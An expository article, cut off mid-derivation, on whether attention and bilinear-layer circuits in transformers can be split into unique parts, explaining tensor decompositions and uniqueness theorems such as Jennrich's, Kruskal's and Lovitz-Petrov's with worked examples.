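# When attention and bilinear circuits can be split into unique parts

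## Circuits, tensors and what it means for a split to be unique

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers study the network's weights and its activations, which are the numbers that appear between input and output. A network is too large to understand all at once, so they split it into simpler parts and study those in relative isolation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats this as a requirement of any reverse engineering. A part may be an attention head, a hidden unit, or a direction in the space of activations. A circuit is a group of parts that together produce some behaviour.

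A split is unique if no other split of the same kind fits equally well, apart from trivial changes such as listing the parts in another order. This matters because researchers go on to describe what each part does, for example that one copies names and another detects negation. If a different set of parts fits just as well, those descriptions may be true only of the set that the chosen method returned.

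### The pieces of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which a stack of layers then updates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum, for each token, of the original vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream. The stream has no special coordinates, because one could rotate it, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behavior.

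Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads, each with four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. To update token i, a head computes a query W_Qxᵢ from that token and a key W_Kxⱼ from each token j it can attend to. The dot product of the query with each key is a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors W_Vxⱼ, multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the stream.

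Written out, the head's output for token i is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OW_Vxⱼ, and the score between tokens i and j is xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_Kxⱼ (up to a constant factor). So the four matrices matter only through two products:

- the score matrix S = W_QᵀW_K, also called the QK matrix, which sets how strongly tokens attend to each other;
- the value-output matrix O = W_OW_V, also called the OV matrix, which sets what the head copies from the tokens it attends to.

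According to *Graphical tensor notation for interpretability*, GPT-2's stream has 768 dimensions, and each layer has 12 heads of 64 dimensions. Each head's S and O are therefore 768×768 matrices of rank at most 64. The layer adds the outputs of its 12 heads.

The softmax makes attention hard to analyse algebraically. Unnormalised attention, also called linear or lightning attention, drops the softmax and uses the raw scores, so the output becomes Σⱼ (xᵢᵀSxⱼ) Oxⱼ. Because this is a polynomial of degree three in the input, *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) could study it with algebraic geometry. The standard transformer keeps the softmax, so a theorem about unnormalised attention needs further argument before it applies to the standard transformer.

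The other main component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a simple version, the bilinear layer

y = P((Wx)⊙(Vx)),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Hidden unit r computes two weighted sums of the input, wᵣ·x and vᵣ·x, multiplies them together, and writes the product to the output along a direction pᵣ. The layer's output is the sum Σᵣ pᵣ(wᵣ·x)(vᵣ·x). In language modelling such layers perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU, a gated layer common in competitive models, so they are more than a toy.

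### Why a matrix does not fix its parts

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, or modes. A matrix has two modes, and a third-order tensor has three. Multiplying one vector per mode gives a rank-one term. For example, the entry of p⊗w⊗v at position (k, i, j) is pₖwᵢvⱼ. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one terms that add up to it. The weights of the bilinear layer define the third-order tensor B = Σᵣ pᵣ⊗wᵣ⊗vᵣ, with one rank-one term per hidden unit.

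With only two modes, rank-one terms are badly underdetermined. Take the matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which has rank two. For every number t,

M = (1, 0)⊗(2−t, 1−t) + (t, 1)⊗(1, 1).

Setting t = 0 gives (1, 0)⊗(2, 1) + (0, 1)⊗(1, 1). Setting t = 1 gives (1, 0)⊗(1, 0) + (1, 1)⊗(1, 1). Both sums are exact and use the minimum of two terms, and every real t gives such a split. This happens because if M = UVᵀ, then M = (UG)(G⁻¹Vᵀ) for any invertible matrix G, and the columns of UG can differ completely from the columns of U.

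*Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (Janzamin, Ge and colleagues, 2019) shows how this affects interpretation, using a matrix of students' test scores and the hypothesis that each score comes from two abilities, verbal and quantitative. We can read M the same way, with a row for each student and a column for each test. At t = 0, the first student has only one of the abilities, the second student has only the other, and both tests draw on both abilities. At t = 1, the first student has both abilities, the second still has only one, and the second test now draws only on the ability that the students share. We can't tell from the scores which account is right.

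The singular value decomposition (SVD) does give a unique answer when the singular values are distinct and nonzero, because it requires the vectors within each mode to be at right angles to one another. That is an extra assumption, and abilities (or features in a network) need not satisfy it.

A third mode can remove the freedom without any such assumption. Suppose a second set of scores involves the same two abilities in different proportions and gives a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1). The same pair of vectors must now fit both matrices, and only the pair from t = 1 does, with the first term doubled for the second matrix. For any other t, the bottom row requires the second term to keep its weight of one, and then no rescaling of the first term produces the top row. Kruskal's theorem gives a general condition under which the split is unique.

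### Three ways to split a tensor

A CP decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of the fewest possible rank-one terms. CP stands for Candecomp and Parafac, names from two separate rediscoveries of the idea, and chemists still call the model PARAFAC. Reordering the terms never changes the tensor, and neither does moving scale factors around within a term, for instance by doubling p and halving w. A CP decomposition is essentially unique if these are the only changes that leave the tensor unchanged. Finding the minimum number of terms, called the rank, is NP-hard, so in practice researchers usually choose the number by hand.

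A Tucker decomposition has a set of vectors for each mode and a small core tensor, which gives a weight to every combination of one vector per mode. CP instead matches the vectors one to one. Tucker's extra flexibility means that the individual vectors are not unique, because one can mix the vectors of a mode with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the core. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, conclude that neither the vectors nor the core entries are directly interpretable. The mixing does not change the subspace that each set of vectors spans.

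Block-term decompositions lie between the two. They write a tensor as a sum of low-rank blocks, each a small Tucker decomposition. A common special case has terms of the form a⊗E, where a is a vector and E is a low-rank matrix. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (2018) counts such a decomposition as unique if any two versions differ at most in the order of the blocks and in multiplying a by a constant while dividing E by the same constant. Different ways of factoring E into smaller matrices don't affect uniqueness in this sense.

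Block terms suit attention because each head contributes one block made of two low-rank matrices. The coefficients of an unnormalised layer with several heads form a fourth-order tensor, Σₕ Oₕ⊗Sₕ, which is the sum of these blocks. Requiring unique rank-one terms would be too strict, since a head of 64 dimensions isn't a rank-one object.

### Harmless changes in a network

A network's weights can also be changed without changing what it computes. Examples include reordering the heads of a layer, reordering the hidden units of a bilinear layer, and swapping a unit's w and v. Other changes form continuous families, known as gauge freedom. In the simplest case, described in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026), replacing a hidden vector h by Dh and the next weight matrix W by WD⁻¹ leaves the product Wh unchanged for any invertible matrix D. Similarly, multiplying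 an attention head's keys by an invertible matrix C and its queries by the inverse transpose of C leaves every score unchanged. For a 64-dimensional head, these changes form a family with 4,096 dimensions, and a second family of the same size acts between W_V and W_O.

These changes preserve the function but alter some of the quantities researchers measure. Suppose a head has two-dimensional keys, two of which are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. If we multiply the first coordinate of every key by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every query by 10, the head computes the same thing, but the cosine similarity of the two keys rises from 0 to 0.98. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) applies this point to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. The objection is that cosines between keys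 can't explain the computation because they aren't properties of it, though KeyDiff may still perform well. Gradients have the same weakness. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that, where components can be independently rescaled in this way, they can be put in any order of raw gradient size without changing the function.

These particular changes can affect a claim about an individual query or key coordinate, but not one about S or O. This is the main reason to describe heads by their two product matrices.

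### Three questions that are easy to confuse

*Does the function fix the weights?* The question is which weights could have produced a network's output, given that output for every input. The set of all parameter settings that give the same function is called a fiber. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call parameters identifiable up to a group of symmetries if those symmetries connect every pair of points within each fiber. The symmetries then account for every change to the weights that leaves the function the same.

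*Does a known tensor fix its parts?* Someone who holds the weights already has the tensor and wants to break it down, perhaps into parts other than the ones the architecture supplies. For a bilinear layer, this question differs from asking what the layer's function determines. Both input modes of B receive the same vector x, so the entries for xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ affect the output only through their sum. As Pearce and colleagues show, any antisymmetric part contributes zero. The function therefore fixes only the symmetrised tensor, in which the two entries are averaged. Symmetrising turns a hidden unit p⊗w⊗v into p⊗½(w⊗v + v⊗w), which has rank two in the inputs unless w and v are parallel. A theorem about rank-one terms of B may therefore not apply to the tensor that the function determines.

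Without further assumptions, a sample of activations does not determine the features behind them. Let X be a matrix of recorded activations, modelled as X = DY, where the columns of the dictionary D are features and Y records how active each one is. This matrix factorisation has all the freedom of the 2×2 example, and usually has more features than dimensions. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to find such features, rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at a time. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states a classical condition that uses the spark of D, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds 2m, no activation can be written in two different ways with at most m active features each. This condition takes D as given, and determining D itself requires strong further assumptions.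 According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn satisfy conditions of this type.

Readers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. For example, *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that a later layer which receives only the sum of the heads' outputs can't recover each head's contribution. This result doesn't rule out analysing individual heads, because a researcher with the weights can compute each head's contribution before the summation. It also leaves open whether the attention layer's behaviour over all inputs determines the heads.

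### Generic, specific, local, global

*An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2014) distinguishes specific from generic uniqueness theorems. A specific theorem determines whether one given decomposition is unique. A generic theorem shows that all decompositions of a certain size and rank are unique except for a set of measure zero, so a random one would be unique with probability one. Generic theorems cover many more cases. Chiantini and colleagues used a computer check to establish generic uniqueness for complex tensors with up to 15,000 entries, at every rank below a limit set by counting parameters, apart from a short list of exceptions such as 4×4×4 tensors of rank six.

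A uniqueness result that holds for all weights outside a set of measure zero may still fail for a trained network, because training does not pick weights at random. Training could well push two hidden units towards the same output direction, or leave one head as a near copy of another, and so move the weights towards that set. For a claim about a particular network, a specific result is more useful, when one is available.

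A solution is locally unique if no other solution exists nearby, and globally unique if none exists anywhere. For models given by rational equations, *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) gives an equivalent condition for local uniqueness, which is that the quantity of interest has only finitely many possible values for almost every parameter setting. Local uniqueness is easier to test, since it is enough to check that the matrix of derivatives has full rank. It is necessary for global uniqueness, as *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) notes, but not sufficient, even generically. *Generic Local Identifiability Does Not Imply Generic Global Identifiability in Linear Networks* (2026) establishes this for networks of nodes that exchange signals through linear filters.

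A small example from attention shows that a split can be unique among nearby alternatives but not among all alternatives. Suppose an unnormalised head has rank-one matrices S and O, so that its output is Σⱼ (q·xᵢ)(k·xⱼ)(v·xⱼ)h. Exchanging k and v changes the matrices but leaves the output unchanged, and Henry and colleagues show that this is the only alternative, up to rescaling. A search near the original matrices would miss it and find them unique. The exchange matters for interpretation because the direction that determined where the head attends now determines what it copies, and vice versa.

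### One layer, two accounts

A bilinear layer can compute the same function with different hidden units, which matters for interpretation. Suppose x₁ measures how strongly a text is French, x₂ measures how strongly it is legal, and a layer with two hidden units computes y = x₁² + x₂². The units could compute x₁² and x₂², or they could compute ½(x₁+x₂)² and ½(x₁−x₂)². Both versions give the same output on every input, and both use two rank-one terms, the minimum.

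A researcher with the first version would report that unit 1 detects French, whatever the subject, while a researcher with the second would report that it responds to French legal text. Experiments wouldn't reconcile them. On a text with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 2, and deleting unit 1 lowers it to 1 in the first version and to 0 in the second. On a text with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the same deletion lowers the output to 1 in the first version and has no effect in the second. Both researchers have correct causal evidence about a unit, but this evidence doesn't show that the layer's function has to be built from such units. The split is ambiguous because both units write to the same output direction, so the third mode doesn't distinguish them.

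*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes existence from uniqueness. Finding a circuit whose manipulation changes a behaviour shows that such a circuit exists. Calling it "the mechanism" implies that it is the only one, up to a stated list of harmless differences, which papers seldom provide. *Position* (2026) audited a sample of interpretability papers and found that work on sparse autoencoders assumes the method recovers the model's true features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them. None of the prominent papers it examined formally stated this assumption.

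## Uniqueness theorems for sums of rank-one terms

The two matrices of test scores in the earlier example share only one pair of abilities, and we can find that pair by solving an eigenvalue problem. The same calculation works for larger tensors and proves the simplest uniqueness theorem.

### Two slices and an eigenvalue problem

Let T₁ be the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and T₂ the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1). Together they form a 2×2×2 tensor T, with T₁ and T₂ as its slices. Suppose that T = a₁⊗b₁⊗c₁ + a₂⊗b₂⊗c₂, and let the factor matrices A, B and C have the vectors a, b and c as their columns. Each slice is a weighted sum of the same two matrices, a₁b₁ᵀ and a₂b₂ᵀ, and C supplies the weights. So

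T₁ = AD₁Bᵀ and T₂ = AD₂Bᵀ,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal. If we multiply T₂ by the inverse of T₁, B drops out:

T₂T₁⁻¹ = A(D₂D₁⁻¹)A⁻¹.

The columns of A are therefore eigenvectors of a matrix that we can compute without knowing the split. Here T₂T₁⁻¹ has rows (2, −1) and (0, 1). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 1, with eigenvectors a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1). The rows of A⁻¹T₁ then give b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (1, 1). Each eigenvalue is a term's weight in T₂ divided by its weight in T₁. The first term's weight doubles from T₁ to T₂ and the second's stays the same, so c₁ = (1, 2) and c₂ = (1, 1).

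Any other pair of terms would have to satisfy the same equations. A matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one eigenvector for each eigenvalue, up to scale, so the other pair would have the same A, and therefore the same B and C. The argument fails if the eigenvalues are equal. For instance, if T₂ were 3T₁, then T₂T₁⁻¹ would be three times the identity matrix, and every vector would be an eigenvector.

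*On the uniqueness of the canonical polyadic decomposition of third-order tensors* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2013) traces this theorem to a result that the early literature attributes to R. Jennrich. Jennrich's version requires all three factor matrices to have linearly independent columns. A later version requires this only of A and B, and requires only that no two columns of C are parallel. With more than two slices, one can take two random mixtures of them and proceed as above. According to *An Efficient Uniqueness Theorem for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition* (Koiran, 2024), the early work leads to an efficient algorithm, but nobody realised this at the time.

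If some columns of C are parallel, part of the conclusion still holds. Rhodes (2010), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, proves that terms with the same third-mode direction share an eigenspace, and that the tensor then determines only the space their vectors span. A term that shares its third-mode direction with no other term is still unique. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025) extends Jennrich's theorem to such cases by writing the tensor as a sum of terms that each combine a matrix with a vector. This coarser split can be unique when the rank-one split is not, and an efficient randomised algorithm finds it. Its terms are a simple case of the block terms that layers with several attention heads require.

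### Kruskal's theorem

Jennrich's theorem doesn't apply when there are more terms than A and B have rows, because more than n vectors of length n are never linearly independent. Joseph Kruskal's 1977 theorem can apply in that case. It uses k-rank as a measure of how close a set of vectors is to being independent. The k-rank is the largest k such that every k vectors in the set are linearly independent.

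The four vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) have ordinary rank three, because the first three are independent. Their k-rank is only two, because the fourth is the sum of the first two. Changing the fourth vector to (1, 1, 1) raises the k-rank to three, because every three vectors are then independent. Changing it to (2, 0, 0) instead lowers the k-rank to one, because it is then parallel to the first.

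Kruskal's theorem concerns a tensor T with a known split into R terms. If

2R + 2 ≤ k_A + k_B + k_C,

then T has rank R and the split is essentially unique. So no other split has R terms, and none has fewer. Jennrich's case meets the condition exactly, with k-ranks R, R and 2. Rhodes puts the condition in another useful way. If we call R − k_A the shortfall of the first mode, and so on, the three shortfalls may add up to at most R − 2. For ten terms, the total shortfall may be eight, and it doesn't matter how the modes share it.

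This also limits how many terms the theorem can cover. In an n×n×n tensor no k-rank can exceed n, so the condition implies 2R + 2 ≤ 3n, or R ≤ 3n/2 − 1. For n = 10 the limit is 14 terms. The limit is lower if one mode is short. For an n×n×4 tensor the condition implies 2R + 2 ≤ 2n + 4, which allows only n + 1 terms, as Koiran points out. Extra modes help, since for d modes the k-ranks need only add up to at least 2R + d − 1. A fourth mode raises this requirement by one, but adds at least two to the sum of k-ranks if no two of its vectors are parallel.

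### Why the theorem holds

Kruskal's proof took 16 pages. *Kruskal's theorem* (Landsberg, 2009) gives essentially the same argument in two, mostly by avoiding coordinates. The idea is to look at the ranks of linear combinations of the tensor's slices.

If we mix the slices with weights x, term r is multiplied by x·c_r, so it vanishes when x is perpendicular to c_r. In the example, T₂ − 2T₁ has rows (−1, −1) and (−1, −1), which has rank one because the first term vanishes. T₂ − T₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which has rank one because the second term vanishes. Apart from multiples of these two and the zero mixture, every mixture has rank two. These ranks depend only on the tensor, not on the split we started from. In any other split into two terms, one term must therefore vanish at each of these two mixtures, so the third-mode vectors also point along (1, 2) and (1, 1).

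With more terms, the rank of a mixture can be lower than the number of terms that survive in it, because the surviving vectors may be linearly dependent. Kruskal's condition guarantees that the two numbers are equal for the original split when enough terms vanish. A rival split must have at least as many surviving terms as the rank, and therefore at least as many as the original. Geometrically, a hyperplane that contains many of the rival's third-mode vectors contains at least as many of the original ones. Kruskal's permutation lemma shows, by induction from hyperplanes down to lines, that the two sets of directions must then coincide. The same reasoning applies to the other two modes, and a last step shows that both splits combine the directions into the same terms.

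### What happens when two terms share a vector

Suppose that a tensor has two terms with the same third-mode vector:

T = a₁⊗b₁⊗c + a₂⊗b₂⊗c.

The k-ranks are 2, 2 and 1, so the condition would require 6 ≤ 5 and fails. The tensor is a rank-two matrix, a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ, combined with the single vector c, so it can be split in as many ways as that matrix. For any angle θ, we can replace a₁ and a₂ by a₁cos θ + a₂sin θ and −a₁sin θ + a₂cos θ, and rotate b₁ and b₂ in the same way, without changing T. The layer with French and legal texts had this problem, because a rotation by 45 degrees turned one account into the other.

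Landsberg notes that one such pair makes the whole split non-unique, even if all the other vectors are independent. But if the vectors in the two remaining modes are independent, the eigenvalue argument still isolates every term outside the pair.

It can also happen that one factor matrix is unique although the terms are not. Kruskal stated theorems of this kind, which turned out to contain errors, and Domanov and De Lathauwer give corrected versions and weaker conditions. Writing r_A for the ordinary rank of A, one corrected version says that C is unique if it has no zero column and

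- r_C + min(k_A, k_B) ≥ R + 2,
- r_C + k_A + k_B + max(r_A − k_A, r_B − k_B) ≥ 2R + 2.

For example, suppose three terms have independent vectors in each of the first two modes and the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the third. Then r_C is 2, and both conditions hold with equality (5 ≥ 5 and 8 ≥ 8). Every three-term decomposition of this tensor has the same third-mode directions, with the same one occurring twice. But the sum of the two terms that share a direction can be split in other ways, so their first- and second-mode vectors are not unique. We can therefore make claims about the third-mode directions, but not about the first term on its own.

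### How much room there is beyond Kruskal's condition

The shared-vector example misses Kruskal's condition by one, and Harm Derksen showed that in general the inequality can't be weakened even by that much. But R is still the minimum number of terms. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, prove that if 2R + 1 ≤ k_A + k_B + k_C, sums of fewer than R terms can't equal T or approximate it arbitrarily closely. Kruskal's theorem rules out only exact equality with a shorter sum, so the result about approximation is new even where his condition holds. Such approximations matter for noisy tensors.

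Derksen's result concerns a condition stated only in terms of k-ranks, and many splits that fail this condition are still unique. Domanov and De Lathauwer report that Kruskal's condition is necessary as well as sufficient for two or three terms, and for four terms if the k-ranks equal the ordinary ranks. For more terms, they list two weaker conditions that every unique split must meet.

One is that all three k-ranks are at least two, since otherwise two terms share a direction and can mix. The other is that the matrices a_r b_rᵀ are linearly independent, and likewise for the other two pairs of modes. To see why, suppose that some combination Σ λ_r a_r b_rᵀ is zero. Then we can add λ_r z to each c_r, for any vector z, and the additions cancel:

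Σ a_r⊗b_r⊗(c_r + λ_r z) = T + (Σ λ_r a_r⊗b_r)⊗z = T.

If the columns of C are linearly independent, the split is unique if and only if the span of the R matrices a_r b_rᵀ contains no rank-one matrices other than multiples of those R matrices. This is because the slices of T span the same space, so any other split must also take its R rank-one matrices from it. Domanov and De Lathauwer credit this test to Jiang and Sidiropoulos. It can establish uniqueness for many more terms than Kruskal's condition. For an n×n×p tensor with p ≥ R, Kruskal's theorem covers at most 2n − 2 terms, or 126 for n = 64. Koiran cites a result for decomposing generic tensors of this shape with up to (n − 1)²/4 terms, or 992 for n = 64.

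### The splitting theorem

The k-rank is a pessimistic measure, because one dependent group of vectors lowers it for the whole mode. Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, replace it by ordinary rank, which they compute for each group of terms separately. For a group of s terms, let d_A, d_B and d_C be the ordinary ranks of the group's vectors in the three modes. If

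2s + 2 ≤ d_A + d_B + d_C

for every group of two or more terms, the split is the unique shortest one.

Suppose four terms have the first-mode vectors from the k-rank example, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Their second-mode vectors are the same except that the last is (1, 1, 1), and their third-mode vectors are independent. The k-ranks are 2, 3 and 4, which sum to 9, less than the 10 that Kruskal's theorem requires. The split is still unique, because the ordinary ranks have a large enough sum for every group of two or more terms. For all four terms, the ranks are 3, 3 and 4, which sum to the required 10. For the first, second and fourth terms, they are 2, 3 and 3, which sum to the required 8. The other groups of three reach 9, and every pair reaches the required 6.

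An earlier condition by Alwin Stegeman, for tensors with one independent mode, also covers this small example. But all the earlier extensions of Kruskal's theorem that Lovitz and Petrov know of rely on Kruskal's permutation lemma and fail once the k-ranks drop below some threshold. Lovitz and Petrov's theorem can still certify uniqueness below that threshold.

The proof works differently from Kruskal's. Subtracting a rival split from the original gives a collection of at most 2R rank-one tensors that add up to zero. By the splitting theorem, if such a collection spans a space of dimension at most (d_A − 1) + (d_B − 1) + (d_C − 1), it divides into two groups whose spans have only the zero tensor in common. Each group must then add up to zero, because the whole collection does. Applying the theorem again to each group eventually leaves only pairs, each made of one original term and one rival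 term, which must be equal.

If the inequality holds for the full set of terms but fails for some smaller group, the first division in the argument still works, so some of the original terms must have the same sum as some of the rival terms. This is a very weak form of uniqueness, and Lovitz and Petrov prove several results that are stronger than this but weaker than full uniqueness. Some of them apply to rivals with more than R terms, which Kruskal's theorem does not cover, and show that under suitable conditions such a rival must contain a certain number of the original terms. For symmetric tensors, they give conditions under which any other symmetric split needs at least a stated number of terms, which can be well above R. These results are useful because a researcher who sets the number of terms by hand may choose too many.

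### Uniqueness that an efficient algorithm can find

Koiran's theorem extends Jennrich's calculation to more than n terms. When R ≤ n, the matrices T₁⁻¹T₂, T₁⁻¹T₃ and so on commute because they have the same eigenvectors. When R > n, they generally don't commute, but each is the upper left corner of a larger R×R matrix, and these larger matrices do. Koiran shows how to find the larger matrices. Jennrich's method then splits the tensor they form, which gives the terms of the original tensor.

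The theorem applies to n×n×p tensors with at least four slices. It requires T₁ to be invertible and no two third-mode vectors to be parallel. The remaining conditions concern the commutators XY − YX of pairs of the matrices T₁⁻¹T₂, T₁⁻¹T₃ and so on. For any three of these matrices, each commutator must have rank 2(R − n), and the column spaces of any two commutators must together span 3(R − n) dimensions. Since only n dimensions are available, R can be at most 4n/3. Almost all choices of vectors satisfy the conditions up to that limit.

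Koiran's limit is slightly lower than Kruskal's for n×n×n tensors once n reaches 10, but much higher for tensors with few slices. For example, a 30×30×4 tensor can have up to 40 terms under Koiran's theorem and 31 under Kruskal's.

### Counting dimensions

If uniqueness only has to hold for almost all tensors, the limits on the number of terms R rise from a multiple of n to a multiple of n². A rank-one term in an n×n×n tensor has 3n coordinates, but two degrees of freedom only move scale between its vectors, so R terms have R(3n − 2) free parameters. If this exceeds the tensor's n³ entries, the solutions form continuous families and no split is unique. Uniqueness therefore requires R to be at most n³/(3n − 2), or roughly n²/3.

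Below this limit, uniqueness could still fail because there is a continuous family of splits that the count doesn't predict, or because there are finitely many splits but more than one. *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2022) mentions an example of the second kind: polynomials of degree six in three variables, written as sums of nine sixth powers of linear forms. The nine terms have 27 parameters and the polynomial has 28 coefficients, yet almost every such polynomial has exactly two splits.

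Their main theorem shows how to exclude this. If R + 1 terms have no more parameters than the tensor has entries, and they show no unexpected families, then almost every sum of R terms has a unique decomposition. The terms must also satisfy a mild geometric condition, which rank-one tensors do. In the polynomial example, ten terms would need 30 parameters, which is too many for the theorem to apply. The theorem reduces a difficult question about uniqueness to an easier one about dimension, because finding one choice of R + 1 terms at which the matrix of derivatives has full rank is enough to rule out unexpected families.

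*On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank* (2011) proves an earlier, weaker bound: when the dimensions are powers of two, decompositions are generically unique up to n²/4 terms, or 1,024 terms for n = 64. The question is now nearly settled for n×n×n tensors. In *Unrestrictions and concise secant varieties*, Jagiełła and Jelisiejew (2026) report that generic uniqueness holds whenever the number of terms R is below the whole-number part of n³/(3n − 2), and they credit this result to Casarotti and Mella. For tensors of other shapes, mathematicians have conjectured a complete list of exceptions to the dimension count and confirmed it in a very large number of cases, but the conjecture seems to be open in general.

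The table compares the largest number of terms each theorem covers in an n×n×n tensor. The last row uses the width of GPT-2's residual stream.

| n | Jennrich | Koiran | Kruskal | Generic uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 34 |
| 64 | 64 | 85 | 95 | 1,378 |
| 768 | 768 | 1,024 | 1,151 | 196,777 |

The general theorem stops just short of the limit from counting. For n = 10, the computer check by Chiantini and colleagues also covers 35 terms, the most that counting allows. The 4×4×4 exception mentioned earlier also occurs at the largest number of terms that counting allows for its size.

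The figures in the last column hold for generic tensors, so they don't guarantee uniqueness for any particular tensor. *On the strong base locus of a projective variety* (2026) gives a criterion for particular tensors. The terms must avoid a certain exceptional set, and T must be a smooth point of the set of tensors with R terms, meaning roughly a point where that set has no corner and doesn't cross itself. Smoothness is very hard to verify, because nobody knows in general which points aren't smooth. Chiantini and colleagues need the same assumption when they apply their method to a given split. Jagiełła and Jelisiejew have constructed a better-behaved space that can replace this set and is smooth for up to three terms. So far it helps prove generic theorems but doesn't provide a practical test for a particular tensor.

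### Which conditions one can check, and at what cost

The work required depends on whether one already has a split. Someone who has a layer's weights already has one, so they only need to check a condition on known vectors.

Jennrich's condition is easy to check, because it takes two rank calculations and a comparison of each pair of columns in C. The necessary condition that no mode has parallel vectors is just as easy to check, and it is a sensible first test because the decomposition is not unique if it fails. Kruskal's condition is harder to check. Computing a k-rank directly means examining groups of columns, and the number of groups doubles with each added term, reaching about a million for twenty terms and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Verifying the condition is NP-hard, so no shortcut is likely to work in all cases. Lovitz and Petrov note that checking their condition takes essentially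 the same amount of computation as checking Kruskal's, because a direct check of either one uses the ranks of all the groups.

When C has independent columns, the exact test from the previous pages requires solving a system of quadratic equations. Domanov and De Lathauwer give a sufficient condition that requires only computing the rank of one matrix, built from all the 2×2 determinants in A and B. For such C, this condition covers every case that Kruskal's theorem covers, and more. However, the matrix is large, with about four million rows and 4,950 columns for a hundred terms and n = 64.

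Without a split, one has to find the terms first. This is NP-hard in general, but might be easier for a tensor that satisfies Kruskal's condition. *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem* (Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan, 2026) gives an algorithm for all such tensors. The algorithm randomly projects one mode down to k dimensions, where k is the smallest k-rank if Kruskal's condition holds with equality, and smaller if there is slack. It then searches for the mixtures of slices with the lowest possible rank, R − k + 1. In the 2×2×2 example, these are the two rank-one mixtures, T₂ − 2T₁ and T₂ − T₁. In general, each mixture is a point where k − 1 hyperplanes meet. Together, the points determine the hyperplanes, which give the projected vectors, and Jennrich's method helps recover the rest.

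The running time is n^O(k), where n is now the sum of the three dimensions. This is polynomial when k is bounded, for instance when the k-ranks are R, R − 1 and 3, a case that was previously open. Near Kruskal's limit for a tensor with three equal dimensions, all three k-ranks are close to that dimension, and the exponent grows with the size of the tensor. The algorithm also doesn't certify its output. One can check that the terms add up to T, but checking that they meet Kruskal's condition is again NP-hard.

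Bhargava and colleagues describe their proof as the first algorithmic one. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz credit Domanov and De Lathauwer with an earlier algorithmic proof, and the 2026 paper with a thorough analysis of the running time. None of these algorithms runs in polynomial time for all Kruskal tensors, and whether any algorithm can is an open question. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz show that computing the dimension of the set of low-rank mixtures is NP-hard in the worst case, so an efficient algorithm would probably have to avoid computing it.

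Koiran's method avoids most of these difficulties. Its main conditions are on ranks that one can compute from the slices, and it runs in polynomial time whenever they hold. A later algorithm by Kothari, Moitra and Wein handles almost 2n terms for generic tensors but needs at least 18 slices. Koiran reports that nobody has an efficient algorithm for generic tensors with only three n×n slices, even for 1.01n terms.

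## Uniqueness theorems for layers with several attention heads

Kruskal's theorem and related results concern sums of rank-one terms, but a layer with several heads gives a sum of larger blocks, Σₕ Oₕ⊗Sₕ. In a head with 64 dimensions, Sₕ is a sum of 64 products of a query vector and a key vector, and Oₕ is a sum of 64 products of an output vector and a value vector, so a single head's block expands into 64 × 64 = 4,096 rank-one terms.

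These rank-one terms aren't unique. Each pair of output and value vectors appears in 64 of them, and those 64 terms add up to the pair combined with the matrix Sₕ. We can split Sₕ in infinitely many ways. But the tensor may still determine each head as a block, meaning the matrices Oₕ and Sₕ.

### How heads can mix

The output of an unnormalised layer depends on the weights only through the sum Σₕ Oₕ⊗Sₕ. With two heads, we can regroup this sum:

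O₁⊗S₁ + O₂⊗S₂ = O₁⊗(S₁ + S₂) + (O₂ − O₁)⊗S₂.

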